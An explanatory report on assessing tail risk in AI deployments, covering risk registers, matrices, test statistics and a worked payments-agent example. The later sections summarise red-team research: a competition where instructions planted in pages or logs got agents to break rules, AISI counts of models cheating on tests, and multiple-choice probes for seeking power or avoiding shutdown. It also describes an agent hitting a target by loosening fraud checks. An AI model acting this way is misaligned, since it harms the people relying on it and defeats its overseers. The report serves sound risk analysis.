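# Tail-risk assessment for AI deployments: risk registers, stress tests, red-team results and lock-in analysis

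## What is tail risk, and why assess it separately before an AI system is deployed?

Tail risk is the risk of outcomes that are rare but far worse than the usual loss. The name comes from a graph of possible losses against their probabilities, where the rare, very large losses form a thin strip at the far end, called the tail. An AI deployment is an AI system in use in a particular setting, with its tools, permissions, users and safeguards. Tail risk matters for a deployment because a system that works well almost every day can still do great damage on a single day. A tail-risk assessment examines how a deployment could cause such damage, how likely that is, and whether anyone could stop or reverse it.

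Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a hazard as the source of a risk and a harm as the adverse outcome that follows. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs over a stated period. Severity is how bad the harm would be, in pounds, injuries or hours of lost service. Risk combines likelihood and severity, most simply by multiplying each possible loss by its likelihood and adding up the results. The sum is the expected loss, which is the average loss over a very long run.

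Touzet and colleagues also cite a 1981 formulation by Kaplan and Garrick that describes a risk by its scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Reporting all three is useful because very different risks can have the same expected loss of, say, £1 million.

### Two deployments with the same average

Two hypothetical AI deployments each have an expected loss of £1 million a year. The first is a refund chatbot whose small mistakes cost its owner £1 million every year. The second is a power grid controller that costs its owner nothing in most years, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a blackout that costs £1 billion.

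The chatbot's owner can put the £1 million in the budget, watch whether it rises and fix the commonest mistakes. The grid operator has nothing to watch. The chance of ten years without a blackout is 0.999 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 99%, so a clean decade is almost as likely with this controller as with one that could never cause a blackout at all. (Nor does "once in 1,000 years" mean that the blackout is centuries away. It is as likely in the first year as in any other.)

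The two deployments are equivalent for some parties, such as an insurer that covers thousands of unconnected systems like the grid controller. It would see a few blackouts a year, pay for them out of premiums and care mostly about the average. But suppose a single operator has £50 million and goes bankrupt once that is gone. Its own expected loss is then £50,000 a year, a twentieth of the chatbot owner's, and the remaining £950 million of the cost of any blackout falls on other people. An operator that looks only at its own expected loss will therefore prefer the grid controller. Even for the insurer, the average is not enough if the systems would all fail at once or if money can't repair the harm.

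### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Finance has two standard measures of tail risk, and the older one, value at risk, measures it poorly. Value at risk is the loss that will not be exceeded over a given period, at a given confidence level. If a deployment has a 99% one-year value at risk of £5 million, there is a 99% chance that it will lose no more than £5 million in a year.

Value at risk is attractive because anyone can check it by counting how often losses exceed it. *Technology Risk Lessons from the Rise of DeepSeek* (Brown, 2025) gives the usual arithmetic: a bank that computes a 95% value at risk over ten days should see a larger loss about once every ten months. If larger losses come much more often, the bank's model is wrong. But value at risk doesn't measure how large those losses will be. Brown, a former chief risk officer of the hedge fund AQR, writes that beyond the limit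 "all bets were off": market prices might not exist, people in authority might be out of reach, and information systems might be down or wrong.

Expected shortfall is the average loss across a set percentage of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. In 1,000 hypothetical years of operating the grid controller, the worst 1% is ten years. One of those years has a £1 billion blackout and the other nine have no loss, so the expected shortfall is £100 million.

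| | Refund chatbot | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a typical year | £1 million | £0 |
| Expected loss per year | £1 million | £1 million |
| 99% value at risk | £1 million | £0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | £1 million | £100 million |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | £1 million | £1 billion |

*All figures are illustrative.*

By value at risk, then, the grid controller is the safer of the two. AnalystPrep's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*, a study text for finance exams, gives another example of this oddity, in which a possible $100 million default has a 95% value at risk of zero but an expected shortfall of $40 million.

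Another flaw of value at risk is that a group's figure can exceed the sum of its members' figures. Eleven independent grid controllers each have a 99% value at risk of zero, but the chance of at least one blackout among them in a year is just over 1%, so the group's value at risk is £1 billion. The teaching notes *Expected Shortfall (ES)* point out that expected shortfall, by contrast, is subadditive, which means that the figure for a group never exceeds the sum of the figures for its members.

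The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, later reached the same view. It proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules on trading losses (Central Banking, *Basel Committee proposes scrapping VAR*) and made the change in its revised rules (The Philippine Star, *Basel issues revised minimum capital requirements*, 2016). The stated purpose was "prudent capture of 'tail risk'".

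*Hull and White on the pros and cons of expected shortfall* warns, however, that expected shortfall is almost impossible to back-test, that is, to check against what later happened. A bank can check a value at risk by counting its bad days, but to check an expected shortfall it needs enough very bad days to take an average. The grid operator would wait about a thousand years for its first such day. An expected shortfall for an AI deployment therefore depends mostly on its assumptions, and a reader should ask for those along with the number.

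The problem is worst when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses are likely enough to dominate the total. Wealth has a heavy tail, so one billionaire moving to a small town can multiply its average wealth. The tallest person alive would barely change the town's average height, because height has a thin tail. If a deployment's losses are distributed like wealth, the average of past losses will usually be too low until the largest loss occurs. Brown recalls that the stock market crash of 19 October 1987 convinced many people in finance that low-probability, high-impact events dominated long-term outcomes. Banks responded by using value at risk for ordinary conditions and stress tests for more extreme ones.

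Brown doubts that the recipe applies neatly to technology, because there are no daily prices to compute value at risk from and past technology shocks differ too much from future ones. Brown also warns against thinking only about the most extreme events. In January 2025 the success of DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese AI model, set off a one-day fall of $593 billion in the market value of a single company. As far as Brown knows, nobody's stress tests had included anything like it. The risk managers Brown spoke to had thought hard about AI but assumed that only a very big AI event could cause big changes outside the sector.

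### A good average and a shared failure

Waymo's driverless taxis have a good average safety record, but many of the cars shared a failure. Through June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million of those miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 crashes avoided. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that also found a lower crash rate.

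On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt, but on 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

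Both records can be accurate. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways. It also counts only crashes, so it would not include a car that drove through a freeway work zone without hitting anyone.

More important for tail risk, the cars' errors came in clusters. Waymo's cars run the same software, whereas human drivers who misread a closure mostly do so independently. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo listed 13 earlier entries into freeway construction zones, with one in Phoenix on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The software had failed to recognise the work zones, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo put the number of affected vehicles at 3,871 and the share with the defect at 100%.

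Shared software can also be repaired quickly. Waymo began sending out a fix on 16 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it. But by November cars were entering work zones again, and the California regulator wrote of "recurrent incursions" that the earlier corrections had not stopped. The episode is good evidence that a fault can be present in every car of a fleet with an excellent average record. Because no one was harmed, we can learn little from it about how bad a shared failure can get.

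A past average may also describe a system that no longer exists. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer raised this problem with Sataua, because Waymo's software and vehicles kept changing as those miles were driven. Waymo uses the crash figures only as a check after release. It decides beforehand whether a new version is safe enough, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. An assessment of a loss that may come once in a thousand years is of little use unless it is done before release.

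### The developer, the deployer and the payments company

Waymo writes the driving software and owns every affected car, so it could find the fault, halt the service and install the repair itself. Most organisations that use AI have less control because they buy the model from another company. A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs, and its developer is the company that trained it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to work by connecting it to tools and data, granting it permissions and deciding who supervises it. Any harm comes from the deployed system as a whole.

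Developers publish a good deal about what their models can do, but these results are only inputs to a risk assessment. Touzet and colleagues write that capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves". A test score doesn't measure how likely harm is or how severe it would be. The same model might draft marketing emails at one company and change live payment settings at another, and the tail risks of the two deployments would be very different. Knowledge of the risks is also split between developer and customer. The developer knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail, but may not know that a customer has connected it to a payment network. The customer knows its network thoroughly but can't retrain the model.

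The worked example from here on is an invented payments company in this position, and all its numbers are illustrative. The company runs the systems through which 40 banks send and receive payments. It plans to let an AI agent, a program that takes actions on its own to complete a task, change the settings in those live systems that control how payments are routed, how long to wait for a reply before trying again, and when to hold a payment as suspected fraud. Engineers now make these changes by hand, slowly and with occasional mistakes. The agent runs on a model from a single outside provider.

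The 40 banks depend on the agent's work, and so do their customers, who need to receive wages and pay rent and have mostly never heard of the company. A typical error would delay some payments at one bank for an hour. The tail risk is a wrong setting that reaches all 40 banks on a payday. The company can only estimate how likely that is by combining several kinds of evidence.

Several parties could stop the agent, but none has full control. The company's on-call engineers can revoke its access if they notice the problem, but the settings it has already changed stay in force until someone restores the old ones. The provider can withdraw or update the model, though perhaps at a time that suits the provider and not the banks. A bank can disconnect from the company's systems, but this would cut off its own customers' payments.

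Before launch, the company can examine the agent in five ways. A risk register is a maintained list of what could go wrong, with a named owner for each risk. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail or cause harm, and it finds failures that nobody had listed. A stress test measures the consequences of severe conditions, such as a payday on which the agent has already gone wrong, for the payment systems and the engineers running them. A lock-in analysis examines whether the company could still stop or replace the agent after its engineers have spent two years not doing the work themselves. Cascade scenarios trace how harm spreads from one bad setting to one bank, and then to banks and businesses that never used the agent.

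## What does a risk register record, and where do its scores mislead?

A risk register is often just a spreadsheet with one row for each risk. It is a sensible place to start because a company can write one before running any tests and without access to the model's internals. Its value for tail risk depends on the detail in each row. A row that describes a chain of events shows where someone could interrupt it, whereas an entry like "The AI makes a mistake" is too vague to act on.

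### One entry in full

The payments company might record its payday failure as follows. Every figure is illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | One bank's computers reply slowly. The agent mistakes this for lost messages and shortens the wait before the system resends a payment. |
| Event | The new setting takes effect for all 40 banks on a payday. The system resends payments that are still in progress, and the extra traffic overloads it. |
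| Consequence | Most payments stop for eight hours. Wages and rent arrive late, and some payments go out twice. |
| Likelihood | 1 in 200 a year (plausible range: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50) |
| Severity | £80 million (plausible range: £20 million to £400 million), most of which falls on the banks and their customers |
| Safeguards | A limit on how far any setting can move at once; an engineer's approval for changes that affect more than five banks; a tool that restores the old settings |
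| Evidence | Engineers made two similar errors in nine years, each at one bank. In 3,000 trial changes on a copy of the system, the agent never sent a harmful setting to all 40. |
| Assumptions | Engineers read changes before approving them. The restore tool works under payday traffic. The provider gives notice before it changes the model. |
| Owner | Head of payment operations |
| Trigger for review | A new model version, wider permissions for the agent, an unapproved change that reaches more than five banks, or six months since the last review |
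| Status | Open: nobody has tried the restore tool under payday traffic |

Cause, event and consequence have separate rows because safeguards work at different points. The limit on settings can prevent the event, while the restore tool works only afterward and might cut an eight-hour outage to half an hour. The likelihood and severity describe the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company has accounted for these safeguards.

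The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumptions. If the logs show that engineers approve most changes within four seconds, the engineers aren't reading them, so one safeguard is gone and the estimate of 1 in 200 is too low. Without a written record of the assumption that engineers read the changes, nobody would know that approval times were relevant to the estimate.

The evidence is thin, and it helps that readers can see that. Human errors are an imperfect guide to an agent's errors, and a copy of the system doesn't reproduce the conditions of a real payday.

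### What the standards call for

ISO 31000 gives international guidance on managing any kind of risk in any sector. Its clauses on the risk process call for records but don't mention a register, so the layout above is one of many possible choices. ISO (2018) says organisations should name risk owners, who have the "accountability and authority to manage risk". The head of payment operations has only part of that authority, because they can suspend the agent but can't make the provider repair the model. ISO also says organisations should document the assumptions, exclusions and disagreements behind an analysis, keep the remaining risk under review, and decide in advance how to treat combinations and sequences of risks.

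The 2018 edition is due to be replaced. ISO lists a third edition at the committee-draft stage, and *ISO/CD 31000*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS, gives 1 March 2026 as the closing date for comments.

ISO/IEC 23894, whose first edition dates from February 2023, is the AI companion to ISO 31000. It keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds guidance where AI differs (ISO/IEC, 2023). For example, AI systems change through retraining and updates, so an organisation has to keep looking for new risks. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* lists risk sources to consider, including the level of automation and the complexity of the environment. In workshop slides on the process, Deussen (2022) had assessors begin with what is at stake for individuals and society as well as for the organisation. The £80 million above therefore includes losses that the payments company itself would never pay.

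The main American document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Identifying risks falls mostly under map, and estimating them mostly under measure. NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These removals do not affect the payday entry.

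A company could follow all of these standards and still never think of the payday failure, because they mostly cover risk management rather than risk assessment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines risk management as a continuing process for a whole organisation, and risk assessment as a systematic method for finding and evaluating the risks of one system.

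### How to find the entries

Khlaaf proposes starting from the system's operational design domain, a term from driverless cars for the conditions in which the designers intend a system to work. For the payments agent, these might be a list of settings, a normal range of traffic and the hours when an engineer is on duty. Each boundary suggests a register entry, such as what the agent does when traffic triples or at 3 a.m. on a bank holiday.

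Ready-made lists can supply risks that nobody at the company has encountered. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, is a public database of risks drawn from published frameworks. It sorts risks by subject and by cause. The causal categories cover whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The payments company could select the unintended harms that AI systems cause after deployment and review each one.

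Khlaaf had already criticised catalogues of this general kind because they don't show how a harm would arise in a particular system, how probable it is or how to look for it. For example, "overreliance on AI" is only a candidate for the register until the company writes down which engineers might stop checking which settings.

A more systematic search is possible with probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use for accidents too rare to have much of a record. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, derive hazards from four aspects of an AI system:

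- Capabilities are the tasks that it can perform, such as planning a series of changes.
- Domain knowledge is its expertise in a field, such as which payment patterns trigger a fraud check.
- Affordances are the access and surroundings that let it act, such as permission to change settings for 40 banks with one command.
- Impact domains are the places where harm would land, such as household incomes or financial infrastructure.

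Assessors take one aspect at a time, hold the rest fixed, and work out what harm becomes possible if that aspect reaches its highest plausible level. They look for harm from competence as well as from incompetence. Misreading a slow reply is an example of incompetence. But an agent told to reduce failed payments might hit its target by loosening the fraud checks, which would let stolen money through. A test that counted only failed payments would record this as a success. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to produce the larger harms. They also have assessors consider aspects in pairs, since an agent that both knows the fraud rules and can edit them is more dangerous than either aspect alone would suggest.

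Assessors then trace each pathway in both directions. They follow the agent's mistake forwards to the unpaid wages, and they also work backwards from unpaid wages at 40 banks, listing what could have caused them. One possible cause is a wrong setting. Another is that the provider withdrew the model halfway through a change, leaving 20 banks on the new settings and 20 on the old. Assessors who started only from the agent's mistakes would miss this second scenario, because the agent makes none in it.

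To estimate likelihood, they split the pathway into steps and multiply the probabilities, each one conditional on the steps before it. The payments company's 1 in 200 might come from these illustrative figures:

- a 1-in-2 chance that the agent proposes such a setting during the year
- a 1-in-5 chance that the automatic limit lets it through
- a 1-in-5 chance that an engineer approves it
- a 1-in-4 chance that nobody restores the old setting before payday traffic arrives

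The answer goes into a likelihood band that covers a factor of ten, in this case 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Severity has six bands. The lowest begins at one death or $10 million of damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. These severity bands suit a developer worried about society as a whole, but nearly everything in the payments company's register would fall in the lowest band or below it, so the company would need finer ones.

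Assessors must write down their assumptions, the quality of their evidence and how far the result would move if an important assumption changed. Team members estimate separately, compare reasons where their estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that survives the discussion. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The final report card gives the highest level found for each group of aspects and for the system overall. A separate tally shows how many scenarios lie in each cell. Readers need that tally because a system with one scenario at level 7 gets the same overall result as a system with thirty.

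Expert reviewers liked the method, particularly the two-way tracing. But the workbook that implements it was an early version in its first user tests, so the case for the method depends more on its reasoning than on a record of finding hazards.

### Why a grid of scores misleads

Many registers reduce likelihood and severity to scores from 1 to 5 and multiply them. The grid of possible results is a risk matrix, usually coloured green, yellow and red. The payments company might use these illustrative bands:

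| Score | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 in 1,000 a year | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | £10,000 to £100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | £100,000 to £1 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10 to once a year | £1 million to £10 million |
| 5 | More than once a year | Over £10 million |

Three of its risks would then score as follows, again with illustrative figures:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss per year |
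|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bank's payments held for a day as suspected fraud | Once in 2 years (4) | £150,000 (3) | 12 | £75,000 |
| One bank's payments an hour late | 4 times a year (5) | £20,000 (2) | 10 | £80,000 |
| Payday failure at all 40 banks | 1 in 200 a year (2) | £80 million (5) | 10 | £400,000 |

The payday failure scores 10 out of a possible 25, which makes it look like a moderate risk. The hour's delay gets the same score, although the payday failure would cost as much as a thousand years of such delays. The mistaken fraud hold scores higher, although its expected loss is less than a fifth of the payday failure's.

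The scores become more misleading further into the tail. If the payday failure cost £800 million, its score would still be 10, because the top band has no upper limit. A disaster with a likelihood below 1 in 1,000 can never score more than 5, however bad it is, which is the same score as a £50 slip that happens every week.

Better-chosen bands would help a little, but the problem affects risk grids in general. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical grid can clearly and correctly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. The share may be higher for a real register, because its risks aren't chosen at random. But Cox also found that grids can be "worse than useless" when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is roughly the situation a tail-risk assessment is meant to examine.

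"Worse than useless" here means worse than ranking by coin toss, and a small example shows how that can happen. Take a grid with only two bands each way. A likelihood above 50% is high, and so is a loss above £500,000. A risk with one high rating counts as medium, and a risk with none counts as low. Now consider three risks:

- a 70% chance of losing £100,000, which is medium, with an expected loss of £70,000
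- a 10% chance of losing £700,000, also medium, also £70,000
- a 40% chance of losing £400,000, which is low, with an expected loss of £160,000

The grid ranks the largest of these three risks lowest. Each of the three has a likelihood and a loss (in millions of pounds) that add up to 0.8. Among all risks with that sum, every one rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every one rated low. The grid therefore misranks every pair of a medium and a low risk in this group, which is worse than choosing at random, since that would be right half the time.

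Careless colouring adds to the problem. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, most of the oil-industry papers in one review coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Even careful designers can't entirely avoid rating a smaller risk above a larger one. In the table that Wisakanto and colleagues use, a 1-in-20,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage gets risk level 4, with an expected loss of $50 million. A 1-in-800 chance of $8 billion in damage gets level 5, though its expected loss is only $10 million.

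People also use the scales unevenly. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) relays a finding by the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard that about 75% of answers on a five-point scale are 3 or 4. The product of two such answers is 9, 12 or 16, so an assessor who is unsure between a 3 and a 4 can move a risk past most of the list by choosing the 4. The same article cites research in which people understood verbal labels for likelihood very differently, even with written guidance on their meaning.

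### Linked risks and missing risks

A grid treats each entry as if it were independent of the others. Suppose the payments company estimates a 1-in-20 chance each year of an unannounced change in the provider's model, and the same chance of a failure of the restore tool. If the two are unconnected, the chance of both in one year is 1 in 400. But if the restore tool runs on the same model, half of all unannounced changes might break it, and the chance of both is then 1 in 40. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components or safeguards fail for one shared reason. Both entries still score 1 in 20, so the register doesn't show the higher combined risk. ISO's advice on combinations and sequences matters for this reason, but a column of separate scores has nowhere to record them.

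A register also has no score for a risk that nobody wrote down. A company that searched for an afternoon will usually have a shorter and more reassuring register than one that searched for a month. Large developers miss risks too. Anthropic's first risk report missed an entire area in which harm could arise. The number of entries, or their total score, is therefore a poor measure of how risky a deployment is. A reader learns more from how the company searched and what it chose to leave out.

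### Anchoring, optimism and the wish to launch

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that AI risk scores in industry rest largely on subjective judgement, and that the errors tend to run in one direction. Optimism leads teams to underestimate the chance of failure. Anchoring keeps later estimates close to the first number anyone mentions, even after new information. If an engineer tentatively starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the team may never raise its estimate to 1 in 50.

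Teams also have an incentive to rate risks low, since a high rating can delay a launch or oblige them to pay for more safeguards. At the payments company, the head of payment operations owns the payday entry and may also be the person who most wants the agent in service.

Most of the evidence that Murphy and Matthews cite on bias comes from research on human judgement and on organisations generally, so it makes bias among people assessing AI risks likely but doesn't measure how large it is. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors using their method may anchor on its ready-made categories and examples and overlook more unusual risks. They add that people find it hard to tell one low probability from another. In the payday entry, if the true probability were 1 in 200, writing 1 in 2,000 would cut the expected loss from £400,000 to £40,000.

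Murphy and Matthews propose replacing the general question of how likely a failure is with 64 factors that someone can observe or document, such as dependence on a vendor or the frequency of security incidents. The payments company might count how many banks one command can reach, what share of the agent's proposals engineers reject, and how many days have passed since anyone practised a restore. Facts like these are harder to skew than a score. But the method adds the factors up, so a deployment with one fatal weakness could still score well if it did well on many other factors.

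### Why keep a register, and how to repair it

The register is still worth keeping despite these problems. People remember ordinary faults because they see them happen, but a failure expected once in 200 years may not occur until all the engineers who understood it have left. The written entry preserves their reasoning, and its named owner has to answer for it. An auditor can also compare the entry's assumptions with what the company actually does, as with the four-second approvals.

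Talbot (2018), a practitioner, accepts that grids can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but values them for starting discussions and directing managers' attention. This is a fair reason to use a grid as a meeting agenda, but a much weaker one for ranking risks by their scores and spending money in that order. Wolters Kluwer, a supplier of risk-management software, suggests that people would do better to map accident scenarios and check that the critical safeguards work than to debate whether a probability is a 3 or a 4.

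The simplest fix is to replace the scores with bands in real units, each covering a factor of ten and none open-ended. The payday failure then has a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and a cost between £10 million and £100 million, so its expected loss is between £10,000 and £1 million a year. That range is wide, but it reflects the uncertainty in the estimates. An £800 million failure would now fall in the next cost band up.

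A company can also keep a separate list of extreme scenarios and review them however unlikely they are. The payments company might include anything that could stop payments at ten or more banks for over four hours, or cost more than the company could pay. That way, late payments don't draw attention away from these scenarios. To keep fantasies off the list, each entry should explain how the scenario could happen, in steps that someone can check.

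Linking entries addresses part of the independence problem. Each entry lists the providers, tools and people it depends on, and a change to one entry prompts a review of the others that share them. The payments company could then search its register for the outside provider's model. If 14 of its 30 entries list the model, a single bad update could make all 14 estimates wrong on the same day.

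## What can red-team results say about rare failures?

The payday entry in the payments company's register cites 3,000 trial changes in which the agent never sent a harmful setting to all 40 banks. How much this should reassure the company depends on how it chose the trials and how many changes the agent will make once live.

### Searching and sampling

Red-teaming is an adversarial search. Testers try to make the system fail and build on the attempts that come closest to succeeding, so their results don't measure how often the system will fail in use. Representative sampling can estimate that rate, because testers draw situations at random from those the system will meet in use and count the failures.

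A red-team search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. Suppose a red team sends the payments agent 500 misleading messages, and five of them lead it to change a setting for all 40 banks. The agent won't necessarily fail in 1% of its ordinary work, because banks don't normally write messages to mislead it. Attackers may also succeed more than 1% of the time, because a competent attacker would reuse the five messages that worked. A random sample of 3,000 ordinary changes may not reveal this weakness, however severe, because it may contain no misleading messages.

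For accidents, the company needs a failure rate, which it has to estimate by sampling. For attacks, it hardly matters that a dangerous input is rare in ordinary traffic, because an attacker will choose it on purpose. The company instead needs to know how hard such an input is to find and who would gain from finding it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) add in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search for failures can turn up some that are too rare ever to occur in use and miss others because the testers looked in the wrong place.

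### What a clean run of 3,000 trials still allows

Suppose the company did sample its 3,000 trials at random, and that the agent has the same probability *p* of failing in each one, independently of the others. The chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

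(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 trials, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. If the agent makes 100,000 changes a year (an illustrative figure, like all the numbers for this company), 3,000 trials without a failure are still consistent with up to about 100 harmful settings a year.

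The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero, because the bound is only the highest rate that remains plausible after the trials. But the bound is far above the register's figure, which gives the agent a 1-in-2 chance of proposing a harmful setting in a whole year. If the trials ran without the automatic limit or an engineer to stop harmful settings, they measured what the agent proposes. The company gave the later safeguards a combined 1-in-100 chance of failing to stop a harmful setting, so 100 proposals a year would mean about one payday failure a year, compared with one in 200 years in the register. The register's figure could still be right, but the company must be relying on evidence other than these trials, such as the engineers' own record of two errors in nine years. To support "1 in 2 a year" by testing alone, it would need about 430,000 clean trials.

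Small probabilities add up because the agent acts so often. The chance of at least one failure in *k* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*:

| Chance of failure per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions | 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

A company that tested the agent in the middle row 1,000 times would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and then a 63% chance of at least one failure in a year of 100,000 actions.

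Red-team trials can easily violate the assumption of independence. If the 3,000 trials were 30 situations repeated 100 times each, the company has learned a lot about those 30 situations but little about any others. Its sample contains only 30 situations, so by the rule of three, up to one situation in ten could still produce failures.

Testers also have to notice the failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated on its tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If the payments company's checks catch only half of all harmful settings, its upper bound doubles to 1 in 500.

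### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each trial. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) began with a narrow version of the problem by estimating the probability that a model responds to a random input with one particular token (a word or part of a word).

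One of their approaches, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and weights each to reflect how rarely it would turn up by chance. This fails if the search finds nothing. Their alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example. The researchers fit a probability distribution to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes an input, and calculate how often that distribution would lead to the token. In their first version of the method, they split each input's activations into two parts and combined parts from different inputs, as though the two were independent. A thousand inputs then yield a million combinations.

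*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies such methods to probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which are too small to estimate by plain sampling. It also notes that the splitting method can give biased estimates, because the two parts are uncorrelated by construction but may still depend on each other in more complicated ways.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied whole behaviours rather than single tokens. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query might produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. A tester who runs the query once will probably record a pass. Jones and colleagues instead estimated each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation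 probabilities. As the number of queries grows, the highest probability among them tends to rise along a predictable curve.

Suppose that the worst 1 in 100 test queries have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1-in-1,000 chance. The threshold has risen from 10^−4 to 10^−3, so the size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On the curve that Jones and colleagues use, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The worst query in 100,000 would therefore have roughly a 2% chance of a harmful answer, about twenty times the threshold for the worst 1 in 1,000. In practice, they fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

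The test of the forecasts used large numbers of model-written queries asking for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries' scores. This is an advantage for safety decisions, because a forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is.

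Another of their experiments is closer to the payments company's situation because it had no attacker. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for instance, to seek more power or to avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an answer from a list is very different from acting on a live system.

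The forecasts never reached more than about a thousandfold beyond the test, and they assumed that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. The payments company could reasonably use the method to forecast from a test of 1,000 recorded situations to a year of 100,000 changes, if next year's situations resemble this year's. The forecast would not cover the first payday on which a bank changes its message format. The misuse experiments also assumed that attackers don't adjust their queries after seeing the model's replies, but real attackers do.

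### An open competition with 1.8 million attacks

Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, studied attackers who adjusted their attacks. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition to make AI agents break their rules, sponsored by AISI and several leading developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model was which, in 44 simulated deployments with simulated tools. They saw immediately whether an attack had worked and could refine it. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and human experts settled appeals.

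The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of them (about 3.4%) succeeded. Zou and colleagues mostly report success per session, which can contain several attempts, and that rate was 12.7%. It was 5.7% when participants addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when they planted instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page or a log. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden words, at 4.2% for direct requests and 36.8% for planted instructions. The payments agent reads data from 40 banks all day, so the rates for planted instructions are more relevant to it.

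The competition showed that the failures were possible, since participants got every model to commit every type of violation they targeted. But none of these percentages is the likelihood of harm in use, which also depends on whether anyone attacks.

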